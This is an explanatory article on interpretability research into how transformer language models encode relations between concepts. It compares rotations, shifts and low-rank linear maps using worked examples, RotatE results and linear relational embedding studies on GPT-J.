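# Rotations and low-rank maps as encodings of relations in transformers

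## How a transformer could encode a relation between two concepts

A language model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has to get from one concept to another. Inside the model, both concepts are vectors, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the model links them with an operation on vectors. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, want to know which operation it uses. One candidate is a rotation, which turns the vector for France to match the vector for Paris. Another is a low-rank map, which builds the vector for Paris from only a few dimensions of the vector for France. The idea that a relation is a simple operation on vectors is older than the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

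### From tokens to word scores

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in an embedding table, then updates it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) process each position separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

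Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so if x is the state before the layer and F(x) is the output, the state afterwards is x + F(x). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In their account, each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes back to it by addition. They leave out layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's input, because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights except for a variable scaling factor.

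A transformer ends with the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the final hidden state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" gets the highest probability when its row has the largest dot product. This holds for a whole region of final states, so an operation only needs to produce a state somewhere in that region.

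In GPT-J, an open model that recurs in this research, the stream has 4,096 dimensions. A single attention head, one of several that run in parallel in an attention layer, works with far fewer, often 64 or 128 according to Elhage and colleagues. They also point out that rotating the entire stream would leave the model's behaviour unchanged if every matrix that reads from or writes to it were adjusted to match. The individual coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning, so a claim about how a model encodes a relation has to concern properties that the rotation preserves, such as lengths, angles and the number of dimensions in use.

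The single running sum is no longer universal. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes x + F(x) as the backbone of modern language models, but it belongs to a line of work that widens it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of large open models, describes several parallel streams that the models mix between layers, although each layer still takes in one vector of ordinary width. In such a model, a researcher has to decide which vector to call the hidden state, whereas GPT-J has a single stream.

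### Subject, relation and object

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris), but the order can be reversed. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) write the same fact as (Paris, capital city of, France), which makes Paris the subject and inverts the relation.

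A relation operator maps the subject's vector s to the object's vector o, and the same operator must work for every subject. For example, the operator that maps France to Paris must also map Japan to Tokyo. Without this requirement, the rotation proposal would be trivial, because some rotation connects any two vectors of equal length. Under the proposal, one rotation works for many pairs, including pairs that were not used to find it.

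The definitions of s and o vary. A name often spans several tokens, and s is usually the hidden state at the last one. For o, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, use the object's own hidden state at the same layer when they test for shifts, but the final-layer state just before the object appears when they test for affine maps. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses the unembedding row for the answer's first token. A model could encode a relation as a rotation between two states of one layer without encoding it as a rotation from a middle layer to the unembedding, or vice versa.

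### Four forms of relation operator

The simplest form is a shift, s + b, which adds the same vector b to every subject vector s. An orthogonal map, Rs, multiplies s by a matrix R that preserves lengths and angles, and R is a rotation if it does not reflect the space. A linear map, Ws, can use any matrix W, and an affine map, Ws + b, also adds a constant vector b.

Suppose the vectors for France, Italy and Japan are two-dimensional. To see how the three kinds of map differ, we can separately apply a shift by (1, 2), a rotation by an anticlockwise quarter turn, and the low-rank linear map whose matrix has the rows (0.6, 0.2) and (1.2, 0.4).

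| | France | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (5, 0) | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| After the shift | (6, 2) | (5, 5) | (1, 7) |
| After the quarter turn | (0, 5) | (−3, 4) | (−5, 0) |
| After the linear map | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | (1, 2) |

The shift moves every point by the same amount in the same direction. The quarter turn moves France by (−5, 5) and Japan by (−5, −5), so no single shift could reproduce it, but it keeps all three points at distance 5 from the origin and preserves the distances between them. The linear map sends France and Italy to the same point, which suits the relation "continent" because the answer for both is Europe. Shifts and rotations cannot merge distinct points, but they could still give the right answer for "continent" if France and Italy both ended up in the region where the unembedding scores "Europe" highest.

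The fourth form, a bilinear score sᵀMo, takes a subject and a candidate object and produces a number, whereas the other three forms produce a vector. The number should be high when the fact is true. Kim and colleagues fit the matrix M so that the score is close to 1 for true triples and 0 for false ones. Bilinear scores are closely related to linear maps, because setting M to the transpose of W makes the score equal to the dot product of Ws and o, which measures how well the mapped subject matches the candidate. If W is the quarter turn and its outputs are the vectors for the capitals, France scores 25 with Paris, 20 with Rome and 0 with Tokyo. Transformers already compute scores of this type, because how strongly an attention head draws on one position from another depends on a bilinear form in their hidden states.

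The first three forms are nested. A shift is an affine map whose W is the identity matrix, and an orthogonal map is a linear map that preserves lengths and angles. The constant b may be unnecessary for some relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that a matrix alone does nearly as well as a matrix plus a constant on morphology, the relations between forms of a word.

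The forms differ in how many adjustable numbers they have. At GPT-J's width, a shift has 4,096, a rotation has about 8.4 million and an unrestricted matrix, as Christ and colleagues note, has more than 16 million. An unrestricted matrix can therefore reproduce a few hundred subject-object pairs exactly, even if the model uses no such matrix, as long as no subject vector is a linear combination of the others. A good fit to the pairs that produced the map is thus weak evidence that the model uses it, and the map has to be tested on other pairs.

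### Singular values, rank and eigenvalues

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into three steps: a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. Either rotation may include a reflection. The stretching factors are called singular values. They are never negative, and listed from largest to smallest, they form the matrix's spectrum. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank, which is the number of dimensions the map's outputs span.

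The matrix with rows (0, −2) and (1, 0) sends (x, y) to (−2y, x). It makes a quarter turn and then doubles horizontal distances. This turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that reaches 2 units to each side and 1 unit up and down, so the singular values are 2 and 1 and the rank is 2. Changing the −2 to −1 removes the stretch, leaving a pure rotation whose singular values are both 1. The singular values of every orthogonal map, in any number of dimensions, all equal 1.

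If the earlier matrix with the −2 had a 0 instead of a 1 in its second row, its singular values would be 2 and 0. It would map the whole plane onto a horizontal line, so its rank would be 1. With 0.01 in place of the 0, the rank would formally be 2, but the second dimension would hardly matter. Trained models seldom contain exact zeros, so researchers use the effective rank, the number of dimensions that account for nearly all of a matrix's effect.

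An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A quarter turn rescales no direction in the plane, so its eigenvalues are complex numbers, i and −i. In general, a turn by an angle θ has the eigenvalues cos θ ± i sin θ. Eigenvalues therefore record the angle of a rotation, which singular values do not. However, counting the nonzero eigenvalues can underestimate a matrix's rank. The rank-1 matrix of the previous paragraph, which sends (x, y) to (−2y, 0), has two eigenvalues of zero, although it takes two applications to send every point to the origin. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match changes neither the eigenvalues nor the singular values, so both are suitable for comparing hypotheses about models whose coordinates have no meaning in themselves.

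### Two early results

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000; journal version 2001), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, represented each concept by a short vector and each relation by a square matrix. They trained the vectors and matrices together so that multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix would give a vector closer to the right object than to any other concept. Minimizing the distance to the right object would not have been enough, because a system can do that by setting everything to zero.

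In one test, the concepts were the digits 0 to 9 and the relations were additions and subtractions of up to 4, modulo 10, so that 9 + 3 gives 2. With two-dimensional vectors and 70 of the 90 possible triples as training data, the method completed all 90 correctly. The digits' vectors were evenly spaced around a circle, and each matrix was very nearly a rotation times a constant factor, although nothing in the objective required rotations. The matrix for "plus 3", for example, rotated the plane by 35.98 degrees, almost exactly a tenth of a full circle.

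The same method worked on family trees, where one question can have two answers. Colin, one of the 24 people in the data, has two aunts. After training with three-dimensional vectors, multiplying Colin's vector by the "aunt" matrix gave a point 1.61 and 1.65 units from his aunts' vectors and 3.06 from the next closest person's. When Paccanaro and Hinton withheld both facts about Colin's aunts from training, the system still found them.

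These results show that rotations and other matrices can encode relations, and that training finds such matrices when it can also adjust the concept vectors to fit them. In a language model, training on text has already fixed the vectors by the time a researcher looks for an operator, so they can't be adjusted to fit it.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, worked in this second way. Their vectors came from a recurrent network, an older type of language model, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news and no triples. To answer "year is to years as law is to what?" they took the vector for "years", subtracted the vector for "year", added the vector for "law", and chose the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. This is a shift, with b estimated from a single pair. In the best-known example, King − Man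 + Woman gives a vector very close to Queen. The largest vectors answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions correctly, while guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. They scored 62.2% on verb forms and 23.9% on adjectives.

A shared shift can be even harder to find in a present-day transformer. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) computed the differences between colder and warmer water words, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", in a small open model, gemma-2-2b-it. If warming were a shift in one direction, these differences would be parallel and their cosines would be 1. The average cosine was 0.16. Water words also differ in ways other than temperature, which would lower the average, but it was still only 0.24 for plain Celsius temperatures. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor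 and Alvarez (2025) take the loss of simple vector arithmetic in modern models as a reason to look for rotations instead.

### The two hypotheses

The rotation hypothesis is that each relation has a single rotation R that maps every subject's vector to its object's vector. In the Lie-group version, R = exp(A), where the generator A is skew-symmetric (its transpose is its negative). The low-rank hypothesis is that the operator is a linear or affine map whose matrix has few non-negligible singular values relative to the width of the hidden state, so the object depends on only a few dimensions of the subject's vector.

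A single matrix acting on the whole space cannot be both a rotation and approximately low-rank, because a rotation has no small singular values. But a model could use a rotation to get from each month to the next and a low-rank map to get from countries to continents. It could also combine the two in a single relation by projecting the subject's vector onto a few dimensions and rotating it within those.

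## Relations as rotations generated by Lie-group operators

The rotations in d dimensions form the special orthogonal group, SO(d). A matrix R belongs to SO(d) if RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, and its determinant is 1. The first condition makes R orthogonal, and the second rules out reflections. The rotation hypothesis assigns one such matrix to each relation.

Two rotations in a row make another rotation, every rotation has an inverse, and the whole set varies smoothly. These properties make SO(d) a Lie group. Because of the smoothness, a large rotation is the result of many tiny ones, and the generator A describes the tiny ones: turning by a very small amount t is almost the same as multiplying by I + tA. Repeating the tiny turn gives the matrix exponential:

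exp(tA) = I + tA + (tA)²/2 + (tA)³/6 + …

Because the generator of a rotation is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), transposing exp(A) gives exp(−A), which undoes exp(A), so RᵀR = I holds.

Every rotation is the exponential of some skew-symmetric matrix, so writing a single relation as R = exp(A), with A skew-symmetric, only means that R is a rotation. The generator A matters when several relations share it. In a graded family exp(tA), t is the step size. If exp(A) stands for "one month later", then exp(3A) stands for "three months later", and a researcher who finds the first operator can predict the second.

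Lie groups include more than rotations. In *Group Representational Position Encoding*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also write a shift as a matrix exponential, by appending a 1 to every vector. The generator A then has the shift b in its last column and zeros elsewhere. Its square is zero, so exp(tA) is I + tA, which adds tb to the vector. *LAG-XAI* (2026) applies Lie-group ideas to paraphrases, using affine maps. The rotation hypothesis is narrower because it requires a skew-symmetric generator.

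### Turning one plane at a time

A two-dimensional skew-symmetric matrix A has the rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0), so the angle θ is its only free parameter. Since A² = −θ²I, the even terms of the power series for exp(A) add up to cos θ times the identity, and the odd terms give the off-diagonal entries −sin θ and sin θ. So exp(A) has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ).

Let θ be 0.6435 radians, or about 36.87 degrees, so that cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = 0.6. The rotation sends (5, 0) to (4, 3). The series converges quickly. Adding one term at a time gives (5, 3.22), (3.96, 3.22), (3.96, 3.00) and (4.00, 3.00). With t = 2, the angle doubles and (5, 0) goes to (1.4, 4.8), which is still 5 units from the origin. With t = −1, the rotation sends (4, 3) back to (5, 0).

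In higher dimensions, a rotation consists of such turns in separate planes at right angles to one another. Memisevic (2012), in *Learning to relate images*, breaks an orthogonal map into three steps: projecting the vector onto the planes, turning it within each plane by that plane's angle, and putting the pieces back together. For example, turning the first two coordinates by 36.87 degrees and the last two by 90 degrees sends (5, 0, 2, 0) to (4, 3, 0, 2). GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, enough for 2,048 such planes.

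A relation doesn't have to rotate every dimension. Zhang and colleagues build a generator from two vectors, L = abᵀ − baᵀ. Its exponential rotates the plane spanned by a and b and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The generator has rank 2, but the rotation has full rank because it preserves the other dimensions. This makes it very different from a low-rank map, which keeps only a few dimensions.

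Rotary position encoding, which gives attention heads information about word order, is a graded family designed by engineers. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the operator for a token at position n is exp(nL), where the generator L sets a separate rotation speed for each pair of coordinates. The attention layer applies exp(iL) to a query vector q at position i and exp(jL) to a key vector k at position j. The attention score is the dot product of the results, qᵀexp((j − i)L)k, which depends on the distance between the tokens but not on their absolute positions. Zhang and colleagues generalise the scheme by learning the planes of rotation during training. They also use shift-type generators to recover ALiBi, a method that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

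### What the hypothesis predicts

| Prediction | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths and angles stay the same | Rs₁ · Rs₂ = s₁ · s₂ | Paris and Tokyo are as far apart as France and Japan |
| The inverse relation is the transpose | R⁻¹ = Rᵀ | Rᵀ takes Paris back to France |
| Chained relations multiply | R₃ = R₂R₁ | "mother" followed by "husband" gives "father" |
| All singular values equal 1 | RᵀR = I | No direction stretches, shrinks or disappears |
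| Eigenvalues lie on the unit circle | cos θ ± i sin θ | Applying the relation many times never makes a vector grow or fade |

The predictions about lengths, inverses and singular values are equivalent because each amounts to RᵀR = I, so passing all three tests counts as one piece of evidence. Dot products can also rule out a rotation before any operator is fitted. If s₁ · s₂ differs greatly from o₁ · o₂ for many pairs of facts, no rotation can take the subjects to their objects.

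The eigenvalue prediction is weaker because every rotation has its eigenvalues on the unit circle, but so do some matrices that aren't rotations. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but it isn't a rotation because it sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), which is 41% longer.

Any two operators can be chained if the output of one is a suitable input for the other. Chaining rotations also loses no information, because a product of rotations is itself a rotation and therefore invertible, whereas the rank of a product of low-rank maps can fall with every step.

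Trained models will meet these conditions only approximately. A reasonable relaxation is to allow a rotation times a constant, like the matrices that Paccanaro and Hinton found for addition. All singular values would then equal that constant instead of 1.

### Opposites

Rotations can encode relations that hold in both directions, but shifts can't. If "cold" is the opposite of "hot", then "hot" is the opposite of "cold", so a shift by b would need hot + b = cold and cold + b = hot. Adding the two equations gives 2b = 0, so b is zero and the two words have the same vector. An approximate match fails too, because hot + b is nearer to cold than to hot only if b points from hot towards cold, and cold + b is nearer to hot than to cold only if b points the other way.

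To encode a symmetric relation such as antonymy, a rotation only needs to satisfy R² = I, meaning that applying it twice returns every vector to where it started. This holds when the rotation turns each plane by 0 or 180 degrees. For instance, a half-turn in the first of two planes sends (3, 1, 2, 2) to (−3, −1, 2, 2), and a second half-turn sends it back. The first plane could encode the difference between "hot" and "cold", and the second what they have in common, such as being words for temperature.

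This argument depends on a word having the same vector whether it is the subject or the object. If a researcher takes s from a middle layer and o from the last layer, "hot" has two vectors, and a non-zero shift can work.

### Reasons to expect rotations in a transformer

Normalisation is one reason to model relations as rotations rather than shifts. In the common pre-norm design, as *ConQuR* (2026) describes it, the model normalises the residual stream before each attention and MLP block. A popular method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Ignoring the learned weights that rescale the coordinates, every vector of width 4,096 then has length 64, so the blocks receive points on a sphere. A rotation keeps these points on the sphere, while a shift moves them off it. Freenor and Alvarez make a similar case for sentence embeddings, which often have length 1 by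 design.

However, placing representations on a sphere does not by itself imply that relations are rotations. The hidden states in the residual stream can still differ in length, and a shift followed by normalisation also gives a point on the sphere. Freenor and Alvarez's method is looser than the rotation hypothesis. For each pair of sentences, such as a statement and its negation, they compute the arc on the sphere from one to the other. They bring the arcs into a common frame, average them, and apply the average to new sentences. This rotates each sentence's representation, but in a plane that depends on the sentence, so there is no single matrix R for negation.

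Normalisation makes lengths and angles more meaningful, so whether a relation is a rotation depends less on how the network happens to scale its coordinates. A network without normalisation could double one coordinate and halve the weights that read it. Its outputs would stay the same, but an operator that used to be a rotation could now stretch some directions. With RMSNorm, doubling a coordinate also changes the length by which the model divides, so the outputs change. Rotating the whole stream has no such effect because, as *ConQuR* points out, RMSNorm depends only on a vector's length.

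Research on images supplied another motive. Memisevic reviews models that learn how one image turns into another, regardless of their content. One network, trained on random-dot images and shifted copies of them, could infer the shift from a pair of images and apply it to a new one. If pixels that leave on one side return on the other, a shift only rearranges the pixels, so it is an orthogonal map. With three pixels in a row, shifting (a, b, c) to (c, a, b) is a 120-degree rotation around the direction (1, 1, 1). Shifting by two pixels is a 240-degree rotation in the same plane. Memisevic shows more generally that transformations that give the same result in either order can share their planes of rotation and differ only in their angles, so one set of planes can represent a whole family of transformations.

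It is unclear how far this carries over to language. Pixels keep their values when a picture moves, so the image vector keeps its length. Nothing comparable connects the vector for a country with the vector for its capital. Memisevic noted that even for images, learned transformations might not be exactly orthogonal, and that nobody had measured how much the deviations mattered.

### RotatE

The closest precedent comes from knowledge graphs, which are large collections of (subject, relation, object) triples. Since these collections are incomplete, researchers train models to predict the missing facts. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng et al., 2019) represents each entity as a list of complex numbers, which are points in a plane, and each relation as a list of angles, one for each point. It rotates the subject's points by these angles and measures the distance from the result to a candidate object. Training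 makes this distance small for true triples and large for false ones.

Sun and colleagues chose rotations to capture symmetry, inversion and composition in one model. A symmetric relation such as marriage has only angles of 0 and 180 degrees. Inverse relations have opposite angles, and the angles of a chain of relations add up. Older models captured only some of these patterns. TransE, which represents relations as shifts, cannot capture symmetry, and ComplEx, which gives each triple a bilinear score, cannot infer compositions.

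The angles that RotatE learned fit the theory. Sun and colleagues trained a model with 500 planes on part of WordNet, a database of relations between words. The angles for "similar to" were all close to 0 or 180 degrees, unlike those for "hypernym", which links a word to a more general one. In every plane, the angles for "hypernym" and its inverse, "hyponym", added up to zero or a full circle. But RotatE, like Paccanaro and Hinton's method, adjusts the entities' vectors to suit the relations, and it can represent relations only as rotations. The result therefore does not show that a network that could represent relations in other ways would learn rotations.

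RotatE's lead over other models was also smaller than it first appears. On FB15k-237, a set of general facts, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.338. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, so 1 is perfect. The published scores were 0.294 for TransE and 0.247 for ComplEx, but they rose to 0.332 and 0.319 when Sun and colleagues retrained both models with their own procedure, so most of the lead came from better training. The gap to TransE was larger on FB15k, where symmetric relations matter more. RotatE scored 0.797 there and TransE scored 0.735.

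Rotations and shifts can also be hard to tell apart for a geometric reason. Sun and colleagues prove that RotatE can approximate TransE by using small angles and a large radius, since a short arc of a large circle is almost a straight line. Similarly, if all the subjects of a relation lie close together, a rotation moves them all by nearly the same amount in the same direction. Testing one hypothesis against the other therefore requires subjects that are spread out.

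RotatE uses the same planes for every relation, so the order of relations in a chain makes no difference. But order matters for family relations, since a mother's husband is a father or stepfather, while a husband's mother is a mother-in-law. The general hypothesis avoids this problem by allowing rotations in different planes, whose combined result can depend on their order. *Orthogonal Relation Transforms with Graph Context Modeling for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) moves toward this by replacing RotatE's two-dimensional rotations with orthogonal maps in more dimensions. Rotations that share their planes are simpler to combine, however, because their generators commute. *MapFormer* (2025) explains that the exponential of a sum of commuting generators is the product of their exponentials, so combining the operators only requires adding the generators.

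### Other rotations in transformers

Some well-documented rotations in transformers do not represent relations between concepts. Rotary position encoding, which *The Token Is a Group Element* (2026) lists alongside other group-based designs, depends on the positions of tokens, not on how their meanings are related. Other rotations connect separately trained models. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that versions of the small model Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points differ by what looks like a random rotation of the residual stream. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted a rotation between different language models on some words and used it to transfer vectors that steer a model towards other words. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. Such a rotation maps one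 model's vector for "elephant" to another model's vector for "elephant", so it doesn't link two concepts. Finally, the direction that represents a concept can change from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's directions before and after the layers in which it forms, across 493 combinations of concept and model. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared a model's direction from false to true statements under instructions to be honest with the same direction under instructions to lie. The two were roughly parallel in early layers and nearly opposite in later ones. In both studies the concept stays the same, and the change in direction need not be a rotation, because many other matrices also change directions.

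### Many subjects, one object

The main objection to the rotation hypothesis is that many relations map different subjects to the same object. Paris and Lyon are both in France, but a rotation R cannot send their distinct vectors s₁ and s₂ to the same point, because multiplying both sides of Rs₁ = Rs₂ by Rᵀ gives s₁ = s₂.

Both results could still lie in the region where "France" scores highest, as in the "continent" example. But if u is the unembedding row for "France", the score u · Rs equals Rᵀu · s, so the French cities must already stand out from other cities along the direction Rᵀu. The rotation only aligns this direction with u. It also keeps all the other information about Lyon at full strength.

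On FB15k, RotatE had more difficulty predicting many entities from one than one from many. For many-to-one relations, such as the one from a city to its country, it predicted the object better than its rivals did, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.909 against 0.894 for TransE and 0.869 for ComplEx. Training could place cities of the same country close together, so the rotation did not have to map them to exactly the same point. In the opposite direction, from the country to its cities, RotatE scored 0.465 and ComplEx 0.543. Rotating France gives one point, and all the French cities have to be near it, whereas ComplEx scores each candidate without producing a point. TransE, which uses shifts, has the same problem as RotatE and scored 0.424. One alternative is to look for regions instead of points. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) adopts the working hypothesis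 that the words that have a given relation to a target word occupy a common region.

Defenders of the rotation hypothesis can restrict it to one-to-one relations such as "capital", but this would exclude most of the data in FB15k. Sun and colleagues count 326 of its 1,345 relations as roughly one-to-one, and these account for only 1.4% of the training triples. The restriction also excludes the cases that would best distinguish rotations from other linear maps. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports near-perfect linear approximations for one-to-one relations between word forms, and worse ones where a word has several partners. A good linear fit is therefore expected for one-to-one relations whether or not the map is a rotation, so defenders would have to show that it is one.

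Alternatively, they can confine the rotation to a subspace by projecting a city's vector onto the few dimensions that reflect its location and then rotating the result. For example, an operator that keeps the first two of four coordinates and rotates them by 36.87 degrees sends both (5, 0, 2, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 7) to (4, 3, 0, 0), so Paris and Lyon can have the same output. But this operator's singular values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which makes it a low-rank map. The rotation hypothesis then adds only that the non-zero singular values are equal. The transpose also no longer recovers the subject, because it returns (5, 0, 0, 0), without the coordinates that distinguished the two cities. Researchers would also have to choose the subspace before the test, because otherwise they could discard whichever dimensions didn't fit a rotation.

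## Linear maps that read the object from the subject

Rotations and low-rank maps are both linear, so a natural first question is whether any linear map takes subjects to objects in a trained model. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) looks for such maps and calls them linear relational embeddings (LREs), after Paccanaro and Hinton's method. Unlike the original, these LREs include a constant and are computed from the model's derivatives rather than trained.

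### Building an LRE

GPT-J continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". The subject's vector s is the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a layer near the middle of the network, after earlier layers have added facts about the musician. The object's vector o is the last-layer state at the end of the prompt. The model's computation from s to o amounts to a function F, with o = F(s).

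F is not linear, but close to any one subject s₁ it almost is. Its Jacobian J₁ is the matrix of derivatives, which records how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. This gives the approximation

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁) = J₁s + (F(s₁) − J₁s₁)

A single example therefore yields a matrix and a constant. Hernandez and colleagues average both over eight examples of the relation to get W and b, so that the map also works for subjects far from s₁. The prompt for each example also lists the other seven with their answers, so that the model is more likely to respond with an instrument than with some other word.

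The averaged matrix turns out to be too weak. Suppose s and o were single numbers, with F(2) = 5 and F(6) = 11, and slopes of 0.5 and 0.7 at those two points. The average slope of 0.6 predicts a rise of 2.4 between them, but the real rise is 6. In the four relations for which Hernandez and colleagues report this comparison, the real change was 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted one. They correct for this by multiplying W by a constant β, which they set to 2.25 for all relations in GPT-J:

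o ≈ βWs + b

With β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject, and its average faithfulness was 17%. Average faithfulness rose to 43% with β = 1 and to 59% with β = 2.25.

### Agreement with the model

The tests covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Most relations were factual, such as a company's headquarters, but some concerned common sense, word forms or stereotypes, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, each only on the facts it completed correctly, which were about half of them for GPT-J. An LRE counted as right if its top token matched the model's, so only the first token of each answer mattered.

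In GPT-J, the LRE method's faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. A shift and a linear regression fitted to eight examples both did worse on average. Applying the LRE method to the subject's starting embedding also gave poor results, so the map depends on what the early layers add.

No method scored above 6% on the relation from a company to its CEO, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of dozens of companies. The relations with the lowest scores tended to have people or companies as their objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

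The choice of layer matters too. For the sport that an athlete plays, the LRE worked from layer 7 to layer 17, and then its faithfulness collapsed. When the prompt left out the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came straight after the name, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. A likely reason is that late layers help predict the next token, which after "Lionel Messi" is "plays" in the first prompt and the sport in the second.

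### Editing the subject

An LRE can agree with the model without reading the same directions of s that the model relies on. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. If o is the output for Miles Davis and o′ is the output for the guitarist Cat Stevens, then the change

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

should turn the trumpeter into a guitarist. (They used a low-rank version of the inverse, because the smallest singular values would otherwise swamp it.) They added Δs to the hidden state, let the remaining layers run as usual, and counted a success if the model's top answer became "guitar". The ranges below come from different wordings of the prompt in GPT-J.

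| Relation | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Country to capital | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Athlete to sport | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average. For the relations that Hernandez and colleagues plot layer by layer, the edits worked about as well as replacing the state for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens. Edits succeeded more often for relations with higher faithfulness (r = 0.84), although the correlation fell to 0.74 when the researchers chose the layer and the rank of the inverse to maximise faithfulness instead of edit success.

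This is good evidence that the model uses the directions that W picks out, but weaker evidence that it computes anything like βWs + b. Since W consists of the model's own derivatives, a tiny step along Δs should have roughly the predicted effect. More surprisingly, large steps also work, even with W averaged over other subjects.

### Morphology without the constant

A rotation has no constant term, so it matters whether the LRE needs one. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* tests this by comparing the full LRE with the matrix term alone, Ws, on the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. Ws needs no β, because multiplying a final state by a positive number doesn't change which token scores highest.

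In GPT-J, the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness on 14 morphological relations, compared with 95% for the full LRE. Shifts could not reproduce morphology. On the other relations, which concern word meanings and encyclopedic facts, the matrix alone reached 40%, compared with 61% for the full LRE.

The gap was wider in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, Llama-7b gave 56% with the matrix alone and 68% with the constant b added. For the colours of things, the figures were 19% and 70%, and adding b to the subject without the matrix gave 45%.

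First-token scoring makes morphology look easier than it is. "Smallest" may begin with the same token as "small", so a map that only copies the subject is scored as correct. Christ and colleagues found that an operator for the first letter of a word also worked well on superlatives, and they suspect the shared first token is the reason. The morphology study reports that the matrix consistently favoured the correct form over the bare stem, so copying can't be the whole explanation. The study did not include an editing test.

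Morphology is therefore a promising place to look for rotations. For most other relations, the LRE needs a constant term, which a pure rotation lacks. A rotation fitted to the data might still do better than the averaged Jacobian alone.

### Probes trained on more data

Eight examples are few for estimating a matrix with 16 million entries, so researchers can instead train a probe on thousands of hidden states. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about whole sentences, such as whether "Yesterday, we watched a movie" is in the past, present or future tense.

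They first asked the model the question and recorded the probability of each permitted answer. Then they gave the model the sentence without the question and trained a probe on the resulting hidden state. The probe has one weight vector and one constant for each answer, followed by a softmax. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the probe's probabilities and the model's, which is zero when they are identical. The probe learns to predict the model's answer, right or wrong, and needs no labelled data.

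The results below are for a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on sentences the probe had not seen in training. Agreement is an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. In the control, Valer and colleagues shuffled the hidden states so that they no longer matched their sentences.

| Question | Possible answers | Agreement with the model | KL divergence | KL divergence in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
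| Tense | 3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| True or false | 2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Fact or opinion | 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Llama was no better at telling facts from opinions than a rule that always gives the most common label, yet the probe could predict its mistaken answers fairly well. A model's answers can therefore be linearly decodable even when they are wrong. Linear decodability also varies between models. For the language question, agreement was only 0.62 in the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

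LREs came close to the probe only on the true-or-false question. The comparison isn't quite even, because the LREs used different prompts and only five examples each. But it suggests that the Jacobian method misses linear structure that a trained probe can find.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* tests factual relations, which are harder than sentence questions because they can have hundreds of possible answers rather than a few. The study fitted an affine probe for each relation, using facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and tested it on held-out subjects. The probe took the subject's hidden state and predicted the direction of the unembedding row for the answer's first token. The study scored it by how that row ranked against the entire vocabulary. According to the study, Hernandez and colleagues had found no linear encoding of this target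 with their method.

With more data, the encoding appeared in all five models tested. The mean reciprocal rank at the best layer, averaged over the models, ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. Because a language model had helped compile the facts, the study repeated the test in three of the models on T-REx, a dataset built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The correct token ranked first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Decoding usually worked best between half and four-fifths of the way through the network.

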